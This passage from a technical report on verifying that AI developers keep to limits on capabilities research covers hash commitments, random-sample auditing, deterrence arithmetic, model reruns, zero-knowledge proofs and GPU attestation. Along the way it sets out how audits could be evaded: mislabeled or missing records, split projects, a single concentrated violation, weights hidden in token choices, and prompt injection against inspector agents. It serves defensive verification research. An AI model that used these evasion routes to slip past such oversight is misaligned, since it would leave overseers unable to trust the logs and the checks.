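The design also implies that percentages are not enough evidence. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as the amount of computing used for training and for inference, would not stop a state from developing AI in secret. The system would therefore capture enough evidence to identify every forward pass (each time a model processes an input). Dean and Larsen's database is much less detailed, but it is meant for an auditor whom a company has let in, whereas Cankaya's system is meant for verification by a hostile state.

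Cankaya's design lets the verifier recheck old records with newer software, which would be useful in either setting. Anyone disguising a project has to guess what future classifiers will miss. Rechecking also helps when honest safety work later feeds into capabilities research, provided the developer has kept the transcripts.

### False alarms

Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and when violations are rare, most of what a classifier flags will be innocent. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that are really prohibited, *d* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of permitted transcripts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is then

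*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose staff use the new model a million times during the wait and 100 of those uses are prohibited. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted work would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check them all, but the wait lasts only 336 hours.

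A second classifier that checked every flag would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 real findings and about 100 false ones would remain. But the two would probably make related mistakes, because some requests, such as one to make agents more reliable, are hard for any reviewer to classify.

Cankaya worries that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, but also that a cheater can dismiss a real finding as a fault once both sides get used to dismissing them. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree in advance on steps for investigating an anomaly until they can attribute it to error or malice.

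Under a cap, false alarms do less harm because the auditor is estimating a share and can correct for known errors. If the true share of capabilities research is *t*, and the classifier catches a fraction *d* of it and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of other work, the classifier will report *td* + (1 − *t*)*f*. For a company exactly at a 15% cap, a classifier that catches 90% of capabilities work and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will report 22%, and an auditor who knows both error rates can recover the true 15%. The correction fails if staff learn to describe their work in ways that lower the catch rate without the auditor noticing. If the catch rate has dropped to 60% and the true share is 30%, an auditor who still assumes 90% would estimate a share of about 19%.

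Nobody seems to have published error rates for classifiers that sort a developer's internal use into capabilities research and permitted work. Cankaya lists two open research questions about such classifiers: how precise they are and how well they resist attempts to fool them.

The closest available measurements distinguish types of work rather than purposes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing to a GPU while it was idle, training or answering requests. The detector learned only from permitted work, which was idling and answering requests. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of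 permitted work.

Those numbers are impressive, but the false alarm rate would be a problem at scale. If every chip in a 100,000-GPU cluster had a detector that raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the verifier would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is imprecise because the rate is based on a single alarm. More importantly, the detector classifies all inference as permitted, so it doesn't distinguish research from other uses of a model.

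Kimpson also found that the detector could fail without anyone noticing if the operator ran training while recording the examples of permitted work. The detector then learned to accept training as normal. A transcript classifier would have the same weakness if it learned from examples the developer had labeled.

### Misleading and missing records

The simplest weakness is that a label can be misleading. In Cankaya's design, the developer may label its records to help the verifier choose what to inspect, but no conclusion depends on the labels, because the isolated machines can compare each one with the underlying data. This works for a label such as "answer to a request", but "safety research" is harder to check, since the data may fit that label and still be useful for the next model.

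A developer can also divide a prohibited project into parts that each look harmless. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study a version of this in which developers split or modify workloads to avoid regulation. They propose a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe, but the rules they consider depend on computational properties of the work. To enforce a ban on a purpose, someone would also have to judge what the reassembled parts were for. The links in Dean and Larsen's database would help connect the parts where one program started another, but they would not show an employee reading the new model's advice and acting on it the next day.

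Some entries will have no transcript, which Dean and Larsen allow for both internal and customer requests when zero data retention applies. The auditor would still see the key, the model, the number of tokens and any research jobs the request launched. That might be enough to estimate a share of computing, but it would rarely be enough to show that a particular use was permitted. A company that wanted to prove it had kept to a short waiting period could retain every internal transcript of the new model.

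Even a complete transcript may omit important parts of a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Inspector agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside a record manipulates the model that reads it. Cankaya wants them to be sufficiently resistant to this, but does not think they have to catch everything. A good enough chance of detection may be sufficient against a developer for whom being caught even once would be too damaging.

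### How large the error might be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. Five of the seven attacks in their diagram affect the step from the chips to the database, and the other two (outside computing and misclassification) affect the step from the database to the published figures. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat.

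Dean and Larsen's 6% is an estimate for a system that companies have yet to build. They reached it by argument rather than from measured error rates, and they say they published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Part of the error would come from misclassification, on which nobody has good data.

If the estimate is right, how much it helps depends on the rule. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research from one that uses 20%. But a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%, which would be a serious breach of a 15% cap. Under a total ban, 6% of a 100,000-GPU cluster would leave room for 6,000 GPUs to do prohibited research continuously for the two weeks.

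## Committing to the records and auditing a random sample

An auditor who opens the log after the 14 days also needs to know that nobody has altered it in the meantime. Commitments provide that assurance if the developer hands over a hash of each record during the work. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer must produce the records that match them.

### From record to hash to challenge

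In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a working version for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, on their data. The customer and the provider first agree on the base model, the data and the settings. At every training step, the provider writes a record and hashes it together with a random string called a salt. The hashes form a chain, so nobody can later remove or reorder records without changing the final hash. When training ends, the provider hands over the final hash, which commits the provider to the whole series. The auditor waits until then to choose at random which steps to check. The provider reveals the records for those steps, and the auditor reruns the steps.

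A company could do the same for its internal use of a new model by sending the verifier a list of hashes every evening, one for each use that day. The hashing would take very little time. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it took 0.079 milliseconds per training step, about 0.002% of the step's duration.

The developer can commit to a model as well as a record, as Wang's waiting period requires. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing commercial AI services, also has the provider publish a hash of its model. The developer can then identify in a log entry the exact weights it says it used.

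The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer submits the hashes, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could keep only those records clean. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends waiting for all the hashes, since a developer that can watch checks during the work may learn something about which records are likely to be sampled. For a two-week wait, the auditor could collect hashes daily and draw the sample on day 15.

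*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which strangers rent out their GPUs and audits are chosen using a public random number. The number comes out only after the deadline for logging a job, and a fixed rule combines it with the job's hash to determine whether the job is audited. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator cannot secretly spare some machine owners or single out others.

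The salt protects the developer, because without it a verifier could hash every likely version of a short record and see which one matched. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) examine this risk for a design in which devices on the data center's cables compute the hashes. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, a table of about 200,000 hashes would let a verifier read every answer. With one specialized chip and a month of computing, a verifier could recover any meaningful passage shorter than about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens under each hash, or hashing many packets of data together. Larger bundles also save storage, but each check then takes more computation. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean rerunning a month of work.

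### False records and missing records

Commitments stop a developer from altering records later, but a record may already be false when the developer hashes it. Xia and colleagues note that a provider using their system could invent plausible training figures and commit to them on time. An auditor can detect such false figures only by rerunning the training step.

Unrecorded work is a bigger gap. It has no hash, so a verifier who samples from the hashes can never draw it, however large the sample.

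Lin and Zhang's market partly addresses missing records. The machine's owner and the market's operator both sign a receipt for each job, and the owner can open a dispute if the operator refuses to sign. Someone therefore loses money when a record goes missing. When a company uses its own model internally, it makes the request, runs the model and keeps the log, so nobody outside the company would notice a missing entry.

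### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, if 0.1% of the records are misreported, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of them. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well on a log of a hundred million entries as on a log of ten million. A large company therefore needs to have only a very small share of its records checked.

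After *k* checks that find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of false records is below about 3/*k*. But in a large log, even a small share can represent a lot of work. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, and estimates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 cryptographic proofs a day, each showing that one request ran as stated. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly five million requests a day.

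A random sample is very unlikely to include a lone false record unless it covers much of the log. If one record in a log of 10 million is false, an auditor who checks 3,200 at random has about a 0.03% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to check nine million. Xia and colleagues likewise calculate that finding one bad step among 200 with 90% probability takes 180 checks.

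The 30 project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's disclosure are a much smaller sample, but they can still reveal a lot because larger projects are more likely to be drawn. Suppose mislabeled capabilities research uses 5% of the computing in the non-capabilities category. Each draw then has about a 5% chance of selecting such research, whether it is one big project or many small ones, and the chance that at least one of the 30 draws does so is about 79%.

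That figure assumes that whoever reads the description recognizes the project. If readers recognize such projects only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 53%. Drawing a new sample every two weeks would help catch mislabeling that continues. If readers always recognized the project, three disclosures in a row would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But readers who fail to recognize a type of project once will probably fail again, so repeated samples would help less when recognition is imperfect.

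Weighting the sample by computing also makes small jobs very unlikely to be selected. On a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, a category with 11% of the computing uses about 3.7 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and a job of 10 GPU-hours would show up in roughly one disclosure in 12,000. This is a problem under a total ban, where a job that small could be the violation, but not under a cap.

Auditors can improve their odds of catching a bad training step by sampling suspicious steps more heavily. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual the reported figures are, take about 80% of the sample from the most unusual 15%, and draw the rest from the remaining steps. They compared this with plain random sampling, setting both to have at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step. When the cheater changed the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, the targeted audit took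 49% less time in one test and 67% less in another. When the cheater skipped updates, none of the bad steps ranked among the most unusual, and the targeted audit took 38% longer.

An auditor of internal use could concentrate on requests to the new model that launched experiments. If 20,000 of the 10 million records fit that description, checking a random 3,200 of them would find a single bad one 16% of the time, compared with 0.03% if the 3,200 came from the whole log. But the developer fills in the fields the auditor would filter by, so part of the sample should still come from the whole log.

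### Deterring a cheat who must not get caught

An audit that would miss many violations may still prevent them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) noted that cryptographers had mostly planned for opponents who follow the rules but snoop, and opponents who will do anything. They added the covert adversary, who will cheat only if it can avoid getting caught. They think this describes many companies and governments, which cannot risk the embarrassment and bad press. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, the "deterrence factor", though they stress that this "does not preclude successful cheating".

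Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements. If *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the loss from getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating is not worthwhile when *qF* > *G*. Cankaya thinks this favors the verifier, because a random sample needs to catch only one instance of cheating. How much it favors the verifier depends on how often the developer has to cheat. The numbers below are for 3,200 checks on a log of 10 million records.

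| False records in the log | Chance of finding at least one | Penalty must exceed the gain by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 3,125 |
| 100 | 3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 1.04 |

A team that relied on the new model for two weeks of research, with agents running experiments day and night, could easily leave thousands of records and would run a serious risk of being caught. Someone who asked the model once which experiment to run would almost certainly escape notice. *Trusting What You Cannot See* makes the general point that a cheat does best against random sampling by concentrating the violations in as few records as possible. If one short use gives the company what it wants, sampling won't deter it unless the penalty is thousands of times the gain.

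The size of the penalty matters just as much. In Lin and Zhang's market, a machine owner who fakes a job gains at most the price of that job but could lose a week of earnings the market has not yet paid out. Auditing each owner about once every three days is therefore enough, even with a safety margin of two. But an AI company might gain a lead over its competitors from forbidden research, and no one withholds a week of its revenue.

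California's SB 53 penalizes violations by up to $1 million. With a 79% chance of detection, a $1 million fine alone would deter only cheating worth less than $790,000 to the company. By comparison, Anthropic's computing bill for half a year was $8.9 billion. The fine's small size is a good reason to move the disclosure into financial filings, as Dean and Larsen recommend. For a voluntary promise, the penalty is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which could be severe but is hard to predict.

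Aumann and Lindell also distinguish between cheaters who lose their gains when caught and those who keep them. They note that robbing a bank is more tempting if the robber may keep the money after being caught. Research is an example of the second case, since a company cannot unlearn a result when an auditor discovers how it was obtained. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty needed to deter cheating is more than twice the gain when the company keeps the results, but only more than the gain when it loses them.

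### Cheating or malfunction

A sampled record may fail a check because the developer cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the auditor's software has a bug. Someone has to determine which, and Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a developer can explain away half of the real violations as malfunctions, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter cheating.

In Cankaya's design, a developer fails the check outright if it cannot produce the record behind a hash or produces one that does not match. If a rerun gives a different output, or the two sides' machines report different results, the parties investigate. This distinction makes sense because a developer can keep spare copies of its records, so losing one is its own fault, but a rerun can go wrong even if everyone has been honest and careful.

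Real malfunctions are common in large clusters. Using figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, or more than 1,300 in two weeks. Some of these will leave incomplete entries in the log. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the data for suspicious failure rates. This would expose a developer that blamed incomplete entries on hundreds of extra failures, but probably not one that blamed them on a single crash.

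Automatic penalties would avoid arguments about the cause, but Lin and Zhang show that they work only if the judge is very accurate. More frequent audits or larger forfeits deter cheats, but they also cost honest owners more whenever the judge makes a mistake. Suppose honest owners will accept losing 1% of their income to false findings, and the judge catches 90% of the fake jobs it examines. The judge must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. If it wrongly flags 1%, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest owners in the market, and neither a larger network nor a longer delay before payment helps. Lin and Zhang would let the judge abstain in unclear cases and would add appeals and human review. A frontier company would have far more at stake in each finding, and would presumably insist on at least these safeguards.

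Attribution is hardest when the dispute is about a task's purpose. The covert-adversary argument is weak in these disputes, because a company that can defend how it labeled the task has little to fear from exposure.

### Reopening old records

Because a hash does not expire, the verifier can audit the records again for as long as the developer keeps them, using a larger sample, a better classifier or a tip. Cankaya's argument that someone who cheats has to guess what future software will detect depends on these later audits being possible.

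A tip can greatly improve the auditor's odds of finding a violation. Suppose a former employee reports that a certain team used the new model to filter training data on the ninth day. The auditor can demand all of that team's records from that day, and may have to search a few hundred records instead of 10 million. Because the developer has already committed to its records, it cannot replace the incriminating one without being detected.

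Storing the records is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answered requests at full capacity for a year, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of text (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. Disks for the developer's share would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. They pessimistically assume that every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper and gets its own hash. At that rate, two weeks of the developer's records would take up about 48 petabytes.

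Some checks require more records. *IMMACULATE* also has the provider record the numbers the model used to choose each token, which takes about one kilobyte per token, five times the storage in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. To rerun a training job, an auditor needs the code, the data and a checkpoint from before the steps in question. Xia and colleagues warn that saved weights alone are not enough, because the result also depends on the state of the training software, including its random-number generator and its position in the data.

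Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. An archive of everything that staff asked a new model would contain much of the company's research plans and would tempt thieves. In Lin and Zhang's market, the service deletes the inputs it has kept for audits once the challenge period ends. A developer would want a similar time limit. For Anthropic's wait, the company would have to keep the archive at least until it had trained its next model, because an auditor could not check before then whether data that a team generated for a safety test had ended up in the training set.

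## Rerunning logged work to check which model produced it

During a waiting period, the most damaging false log entry would be one that names an older, permitted model for work the new model did. If the developer wrote the false name before committing to the record, the hash will still match. An auditor who draws that entry can test it by recomputation, running the older model on the same input to see whether it produces the recorded answer.

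### How a rerun works

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one of the high-scoring tokens with some randomness. The randomness comes from a seed, a number that a fixed procedure expands into the random numbers the program needs. The same weights, input, settings and seed should therefore produce the same answer.

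The record has to contain everything that goes into this calculation: the hash of the weights, the full input and output, the seed, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Dean and Larsen's database has fields for the model and the transcript but would need others for the rest.

The auditor checks the declared weights against their hash and loads them onto machines it trusts. It can then give the model the input and the recorded answer together, rather than generating the answer again, as in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). This yields the scores for every position in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer. It also keeps one small difference from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the model scores each position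 using the recorded words before it. If the record has "the cat sat on" and the rerun picks "beside" instead of "on", a model generating its own answer would continue from "beside" and soon produce a different text.

Suppose an engineer used the new model on the fifth day but the log names the old one. If the auditor reran the old model with the same text and seed, its tokens would probably differ from the logged ones at many positions, giving far more mismatches than an accurate log would. The rerun requires the old model's weights, which the developer will not want to hand over. Cankaya's system for rival states therefore keeps the rerun machines isolated inside the developer's data center.

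### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. A computer that kept three digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would round 100.4 down to 100 twice and get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 up to 101. A GPU divides long sums among many small units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. On a busy server, the batch size changes from moment to moment.

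These rounding errors are tiny, but they can change the chosen token when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which got 80 different answers when it ran one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times with the sampling randomness switched off. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, add another source of variation, because the other requests in a batch can affect which parts a token goes through.

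An auditor who demanded identical answers would reject a lot of honest work. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) reran honest answers from four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of the answers contained at least one difference. Most of the differences occurred where the model's top two candidate tokens were nearly tied. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens changed where the top two were closest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart.

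### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures how large each difference is. The auditor regenerates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to the scores from the rerun. If *z*(*i*) is the resulting score of token *i*, *t* is the recorded token and *m* is the token with the highest score, the divergence at that position is

*δ* = *z*(*m*) − *z*(*t*).

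The divergence is zero when the tokens agree, small when they were nearly tied, and large when the declared model was very unlikely to pick the recorded token. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using A100 and H200 GPUs and about a million tokens per configuration. With false alarms held to 1%, they could detect almost perfectly within 300 tokens when a model was run at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision, which makes it cheaper and slightly worse. With the same limit on false alarms, compressing only the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds no overhead while the model is running, apart from keeping the seeds.

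Differences in hardware made the results worse for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When its honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 setups, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the auditor's setup matched the developer's. An auditor of internal use could insist on matching hardware, since the reruns would probably take place in the same building as the original runs.

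Those tests changed how a model ran but did not substitute one checkpoint for another. A new generation of model should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy of the correct model, because the copy is meant to behave like the original. Two checkpoints saved a day apart could be much harder to distinguish. That would matter for a rule like Wang's, where each checkpoint has its own waiting period.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers the model computes internally instead of the tokens. As the model runs, the developer saves a compressed fingerprint of these numbers, which takes up less than one byte per token in easy cases and up to about 30 in the hardest one tested. An auditor can use the fingerprints to detect 4-bit precision from two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues warn that fingerprints of this kind show only that a model could have processed the text, not that the model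 wrote it. The auditor still needs the seed and the token comparison to find out which model wrote an answer.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for judging records one at a time. An auditor who checked 3,200 honest answers separately would expect about 32 false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor accumulates evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs. This guarantee requires the prompts, model and software to stay similar to those used for calibration, which would be difficult for a research company. The monitor is also designed to detect misbehavior that continues over many answers, so one false record would not set it off.

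### Making the rerun exact

If the rerun reproduced every bit, the auditor would need no threshold for acceptable differences, and a change to the weights too small to alter many tokens could still show up in the numbers used to compute them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that gives identical results on different GPUs by making every chip add numbers in the same order. This slows the chips down because they can do less of the work in parallel.

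| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, answering | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Llama 1B, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Llama 1B, answering | T4 (16 GB) | 218% |
| Llama 8B, answering | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

RepOps works only on single GPUs and at 32-bit precision, whereas frontier models run on many GPUs at lower precision. Arun and colleagues combine RepOps with a way of settling disputes, in which two or more parties run the same job and a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation on which they disagree. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. If at least one party is honest, the referee accepts the right result. For an internal log, the developer and the verifier could be the two parties,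 and the referee could be a third party with very little computing power.

Later work has made exact reruns faster or extended them to more hardware. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, and got 1,000 identical runs from Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the basic version reduces throughput by about 61.5%, while *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the reduction at about 20%. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results whichever other requests share the server, but treats each type of GPU as a separate case. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips for a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic. Replacing rounded numbers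 with whole ones avoids the problem altogether. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), a language model using this method produced the same output scores on two different families of processor.

Cankaya found that special routines are mostly unnecessary if the developer records enough information. Unmodified software gave identical results on repeated runs when the chip type, exact weights, software versions, batch size, and division of the model among chips stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes much during normal use, and recording it takes one number per step. Some models with compressed integer weights were exceptions because their routines added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

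The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips. In a test on the attention part of Qwen3-4B, it correctly predicted all 71 million values compared. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the overhead of imitating the chips is included. That is a trivial expense for a frontier company, and the program would suit a verifier that didn't trust the developer's chips.

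Exact reruns can reveal work that the developer left out of the log. If a server processed an unrecorded request together with the recorded ones, the larger batch could change the rounding errors in the recorded answers. Some batch sizes give identical results, so this evidence is not always present. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size make reruns easier but remove this evidence, so a verifier might prefer that the developer not use them.

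Cankaya has not yet imitated a mixture-of-experts model, as most frontier models are, and did not test training. Training matters for a ban on capabilities research because the new model might help with a training job as well as answer questions. Routines for exactly repeatable training exist. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that these routines slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%.

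### What a tolerance leaves unchecked

If an auditor tolerates small differences, more than one token will pass the check at some positions, and whoever controls the server can choose among them. Rinberg and colleagues studied this choice because an attacker could use it to hide stolen weights in ordinary answers. If *n* tokens pass at a position, the choice can carry at most log₂ *n* hidden bits. For example, if two tokens pass at 2% of positions and only one passes everywhere else, a 600-token answer could carry at most 12 hidden bits.

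Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could be hidden without detection, so stealing the weights this way would take at least 200 times as long. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. The limit holds only if the log is trustworthy, the rerun server is uncompromised and there is no other way to send data out.

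That limit is strong for weights, which are enormous, but much weaker for something short, such as an experiment's result. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise say that the slow leaks their monitor misses could still carry small secrets. With an exact rerun, no one could blame a suspicious token on rounding.

### Proofs without a trusted rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the verifier that a committed model produces a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. The verifier does not have to rerun the model or trust any particular machine. A chip that signs a statement about which model it ran would also make a rerun unnecessary, but the verifier would have to trust the chip.

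To make such a proof, the developer writes the entire computation as equations in whole-number arithmetic and commits to the values in them. The verifier, or a procedure that replaces it, then issues random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. A technique called sumcheck makes this efficient for the long sums that make up most of a model's computation. Each challenge halves the number of terms left to consider, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

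For many systems, checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares published systems, including the one in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) covers models with up to 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the steps in the computation. The systems prove different things on different hardware, so the figures give only a rough idea of relative speed.

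| System | Model size | What it proves | Time to make the proof | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Most operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds | One A100 |
| DeepProve | 124 million | A whole answer | One minute per 174 tokens | CPU server |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of a run | 1,259 seconds | CPU server |
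| Attestable | 31 billion | An answer | One second per 53 tokens | One H100 |

These times, except Attestable's, would make it impractical to prove every internal use of a model. Proving a random sample is more realistic, as in Cankaya's example of 100 GPUs producing proofs for a large fleet. Proofs take longer for larger models, though perhaps not in proportion to their size. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long.

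Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about a thousand times as long as running it. One reason, Xia and colleagues explain, is that the proofs use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, low-precision multiplication. Another is that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For this step, those values and the related data total about 2.9 terabytes, so the GPU has to process them one layer at a time.

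*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a much faster alternative that checks only selected paths through the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the proof has to include some of the weights, which a developer may not want to reveal to a rival.

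Lim and Yong's sampling is likely to miss an isolated fault. If exactly one part of the 70-billion-parameter run is false, a single audit has less than a 2% chance of checking it, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance. Their prototype also does not hide the weights.

A more basic problem is that most of these systems prove the calculations of a whole-number approximation of the model, not the rounded arithmetic that the GPU performed. Lim and Yong compared their approximation with the original model at about 335,000 positions in a text, and the two chose the same next token about 85% of the time. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, honest reruns agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Because the approximation would often give a different answer, a developer that did its ordinary work on the original model could not simply prove its log entries afterwards,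 and would have to use the approximation for the work itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the GPU's actual arithmetic without revealing the model's design. They think a working version could be ready in about 36 months. It would initially cover only the main training run of a model that is not a mixture of experts, so it would not cover the everyday requests that make up most of an internal log.

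### From the right model to a permitted use

A perfect match shows only that the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input. Lim and Yong point out that a proof of a replay is no evidence that the original run took place. The verifier therefore also needs evidence linking the record to the original run, such as a hash taken by a device on the cable as the output was sent. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed such devices, treat whether a workload was allowed as a separate problem and do not try to solve it. A rerun cannot solve it either, because the output would match exactly whether it went to a safety team or to the team training the next model.

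## Trusted hardware and signed statements about what ran

With attestation, the chip doing the work signs a statement at the time that identifies the software and model it is running, whereas a rerun happens later and on other machines. To rely on this statement, the verifier has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and everyone who has had physical access to it.

### From power-on to a signed report

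The attestation features in today's AI chips come from confidential computing, which cloud companies offer to customers who don't want the company to see their data. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates the program from the machine's owner. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this works on two recent generations of NVIDIA's data center GPUs.

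When NVIDIA makes one of these GPUs, it fuses a secret key into the chip. At power-on, secure boot checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and stops any other firmware from running. Nobody can then change the firmware until the next reset. The server's main processor, which must be an Intel or AMD model with its own TEE, starts a virtual machine whose memory the server's administrators cannot read or alter. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also switches off its debugging port and performance counters, which could reveal what it is doing.

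In the next step, measurement, the main processor records a hash of the software that the virtual machine starts with, and the GPU reports its own firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signatures on both reports and compares the reported values with a list of known-good ones. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service in which NVIDIA makes this comparison. Once the machine has passed, the model's owner can send it the key that decrypts the weights.

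Suppose a developer wants to prove that a server could run only the older model during a waiting period. An auditor would read the server's startup program and confirm that it rejects any weights whose hash differs from the older model's. If the hardware's signed report contains the hash of that program, the server started with the program the auditor read. The report would not list the requests the server answered, though, because attestation typically happens only once, at startup.

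Confidential computing reduces a model's output only slightly. NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters under 14 loads, and the protection reduced its output by between 1% and 7.5%, or just under 4% on average. On a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, a 4% loss would equal the work of 4,000 GPUs, but the relative overhead is still far lower than that of making reruns exact with RepOps.

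### A certificate for one request

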